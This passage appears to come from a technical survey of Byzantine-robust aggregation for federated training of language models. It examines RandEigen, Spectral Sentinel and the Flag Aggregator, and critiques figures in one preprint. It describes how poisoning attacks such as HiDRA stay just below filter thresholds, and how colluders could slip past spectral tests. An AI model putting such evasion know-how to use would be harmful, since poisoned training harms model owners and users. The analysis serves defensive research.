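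HiDRA exploits this loss by placing the malicious updates just below the threshold in each block. Larger blocks reduce the loss only slowly. When Lee and colleagues raised the block size from 1,000 to 5,000, the time per training step rose from 35 to 263 seconds, while √b fell only by a factor of 2.2. Huang, Shao and Baluta therefore conclude in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) that filters which need the variance over all the parameters cannot reach their theoretical guarantees on large language models. They consider RandEigen the strongest practical alternative.

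The server can split the computation across blocks of the update and still give each client a single score. As with Krum, it can add up the blocks' Gram matrices or random projections before scoring the clients. The guarantee for the whole update then still holds, even when a single layer is too large for one machine.

Filtering each layer separately is a compromise. If system B has 24 layers, its guarantee weakens by a factor of √24, or about 4.9. But an attack confined to one layer is easier to detect, because the server has to distinguish it only from that layer's noise. The server can keep the 24 small matrices and run both checks.

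### What happens to honest clients with unusual data

In the nine-client example, the covariance matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 4/9, which comes entirely from the difference between the majority's (1, 0) and the minority's (0, 1). The minority lies twice as far from the mean as the majority, so its squared score is four times as high.

RandEigen would remove all three minority clients in the first pass, along with each majority client with probability 1/2. The result is (1, 0), the same as Krum's, with an error of 0.47. In one round out of 64, it would remove all nine clients, so a program needs a rule for that case. (Nine clients are too few for the theorem, which needs at least 12 for f = 1.)

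In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) fine-tuned language models with 30 clients, all of which followed the protocol. Most clients trained on human-written text, and the rest trained on watermarked text from another language model. The watermark is a hidden statistical signal that lets its owner detect later whether a model learned from the text. The server ran RandEigen to remove the watermark, but the experiment also shows how the filter treats an honest minority. The table gives averages over the layers of a 160-million-parameter model.

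| Clients with watermarked text | Share of them that survived | Share of removed clients that were ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 3.5% | 48.2% |
| 5 of 30 | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| 9 of 30 | 9.9% | 50.1% |

In every case, about half of the removed clients were ordinary, which follows from how RandEigen sets its probabilities. If w of n clients differ from the rest in the same way, the mean lies w/n of the way from the majority to this minority. The majority's scores are then w/(n − w) times the minority's, so one pass removes each of the n − w majority clients with probability w/(n − w). On average, it removes w majority clients, as many as there are in the minority.

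The filter removed the minority mainly because text written by a language model already differs enough from human text, even without a watermark. With a watermarking method that does not distort the text's distribution, only 0.2% of the minority survived. When all the clients trained on machine-written text, 60.7% of the minority survived, and 92.9% of the removed clients were ordinary. These percentages suggest that two of the 30 clients had the watermark, in which case the filter was removing about 11 clients per layer roughly at random.

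If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average score among 30 clients is about a third of the highest, so the first pass removes about a third of the clients even when none stands out. Huang and colleagues (2026) also note that RandEigen always filters at least once, even when the error is already small. Removing clients this way makes the averages noisier.

The evaluation loss rose by at most 0.34% in the 2025 experiments, which appears small. However, this figure does not show what the model failed to learn from the minority, because the ordinary clients had IID data and Huang and colleagues measured the loss on clean held-out text.

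### Spectral Sentinel's approach

Mishra proposes to tell attackers from unusual honest clients by looking at all the eigenvalues together. Spectral Sentinel, described in a preprint from December 2025, compresses G with Frequent Directions and compares the eigenvalues with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of pure random noise. It makes two comparisons:

- **The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the eigenvalues and the one the law predicts.
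- **The tail test** counts the eigenvalues that lie well above the largest value the law allows.

If the gap exceeds a limit or the count exceeds f, the server identifies the Byzantine clients and averages the rest. Mishra does not give the steps of the routine that the pseudocode uses to identify these clients, although the routine determines which clients are removed.

Mishra's central claim is that honest updates follow the law even when the data are extremely non-IID, and that attacks disturb it. In tests with a 25-million-parameter image model and 50 clients, 40% of them Byzantine, Mishra reports a mean accuracy of 78.4% over 12 attacks, compared with 63.4% for the best other methods. For a 345-million-parameter language model with 64 clients, reported memory use is 890 MB instead of 28 GB. Perplexity (lower is better) was 24.3 under attack, compared with 21.1 without an attack and more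 than 52 for the other methods.

These are Mishra's own results, and the preprint leaves the full proofs of two main theorems for an extended version. Its code is public, so others can try to replicate the figures.

### Do honest updates follow the Marchenko–Pastur law?

Suppose the n × d entries of G are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The law describes the eigenvalues of GᵀG/n when n and d are both large. In its standard form, with γ = d/n, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between

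σ²(1 − √γ)² and σ²(1 + √γ)²

and their density at λ is proportional to √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋))/λ, where λ₋ and λ₊ are these two limits. If d is larger than n, the remaining d − n eigenvalues are zero.

Mishra uses the same matrix but sets γ = n/d when it should be d/n. The eigenvalues add up to about dσ², and at most n of them are non-zero, so the non-zero ones average about dσ²/n, or 500,000σ² in system A. The standard formula gives values around this average, while Mishra's puts them all within 0.3% of σ². The mistake could go unnoticed in a program that estimates σ² from the eigenvalues, because γ = n/d is correct for the smaller matrix GGᵀ/d.

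With the correct ratio, the law gives an extremely narrow range for the non-zero eigenvalues when d is much larger than n. In system A, they would all have to lie within 0.3% of their average, which requires the updates to be nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. A client whose noise variance was 1% above everyone else's would fall outside the range. The range is wider if some parameters vary much more than others, but how much wider depends on the model and can't be calculated from this form of the law.

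Real updates also violate the assumption of independent entries. Under the law, no small set of directions would dominate, but Feinberg and colleagues found that most of the energy in each layer's gradients lay in a few directions. Mishra gives effective ranks below 128 for common image models and describes the gradients of attention layers as rank-deficient. Even the gradient that all honest clients share violates the law, because the pseudocode does not subtract the mean. In system A, this shared part exceeds the noise in its direction once the gradient is longer than 0.14 standard deviations of an update.

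Non-IID data add further outliers, as the nine-client example shows. If a third of the clients in system A share a difference of only 0.3 standard deviations from the rest, they roughly double the top eigenvalue. The language-model clients with machine-written text were such a group, and a filter based on the top eigenvector found nearly all of them. Mishra's proof sketch treats the differences between honest clients as independent random vectors with bounded variance, which excludes the shared differences that make non-IID data difficult.

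Even if the law holds, the tests can miss attacks. The tail test requires more than f outliers, but replacing f rows of a matrix can push at most f eigenvalues above the honest maximum, so an attack cannot trigger the test by itself. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss colluders who add ordinary noise to one shared shift, because they displace only one eigenvalue. Among 50 eigenvalues, this changes the test's gap by at most 0.02, while the usual 5% limit for 50 independent values is about 0.19. This attack would be much easier to detect from the top eigenvalue alone, which a simple spectral filter uses.

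### Checking Spectral Sentinel's figures

Mishra gives the sketch's memory as O(k²) in the abstract and O(kd) in the algorithm's description, where k is the number of rows. Only O(kd) is right for Frequent Directions (see the previous section). The reported memory is 65, 260, 1,024 and 4,096 MB for k = 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. These figures equal 4k² kilobytes, apart from rounding, regardless of model size. A k × k matrix of 4-byte numbers would take 4k² bytes, a thousandth as much.

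The 890 MB figure for the language model also cannot be right if numbers take 4 bytes, because a single update would then take 1.38 GB. The full covariance matrix would take 476 petabytes, not 28 GB. The pseudocode still builds a d by d matrix after sketching.

The paper is also inconsistent about model size. The abstract claims detection on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the list of contributions and the conclusion say 345 million, which is the size of the largest model in the experiments.

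The average accuracies of the other methods coincide in a way that is hard to explain:

| Methods | Mean accuracy over 12 attacks |
|---|---|
| FLTrust, FLAME, CRFL, ByzShield | 63.4% each |
| Geometric median | 60.1% |
| Krum, Bulyan++, trimmed mean, SignGuard | 58.4% each |
| Plain average, coordinate-wise median | 48.4% each |

Four different algorithms are unlikely to average the same accuracy to a tenth of a point over 12 attacks, let alone in two separate groups. Mishra does not explain the match, so the 15-point lead cannot be taken at face value. The preprint gives separate results for this model under only one attack, where SignGuard reached 74.1% and Spectral Sentinel 82.4%, a gap of about 8 points.

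The recommended sketch sizes are also puzzling, because a sketch with at least as many rows as there are clients loses nothing, and no experiment at the three model scales had more than 64 clients. Yet accuracy supposedly rises from 86.5% with 128 rows to 89.5% with 1,024. Extra rows could matter only if the sketch covered several rounds, and in the pseudocode it does not. The rank of a round's updates also cannot exceed the number of clients, so a round with 64 clients cannot have the rank above 200 that Mishra gives for transformers.

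Mishra claims that detection becomes impossible for any method once σ²f² reaches 0.25. Multiplying the loss function by 10 multiplies every update by 10 and σ² by 100, but makes attackers no harder to find, so no fixed threshold on σ²f² can be universal. Mishra also reports 82.5% detection beyond the threshold when random noise is added for privacy. If noise made detection possible, a server could add it to the updates itself, so detection beyond the threshold would not be impossible.

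Comparing eigenvalues with those of noise may still be useful, but the preprint does not show that Spectral Sentinel avoids filtering out honest minorities. An operator could test this by running the attack-free check described earlier on the public code.

### Keeping directions instead of clients

The Flag Aggregator also uses the main directions of the updates, but keeps every client. It fits a low-dimensional subspace to the updates, using a loss that limits the influence of updates far from the subspace. It then projects every update onto the subspace and averages the results. An attacker's update affects the average only to the extent that it lies in directions that fit the other clients' updates.

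The number of dimensions in the subspace determines whether a minority's updates affect the aggregate. With one dimension, the subspace that best fits the nine honest clients is the line through (1, 0). Projecting the three (0, 1) updates onto it gives zero, so the aggregate is (2/3, 0), which is 0.33 from the honest mean. With two dimensions, the aggregate equals the honest mean, but the model has only two parameters, so this is the same as plain averaging.
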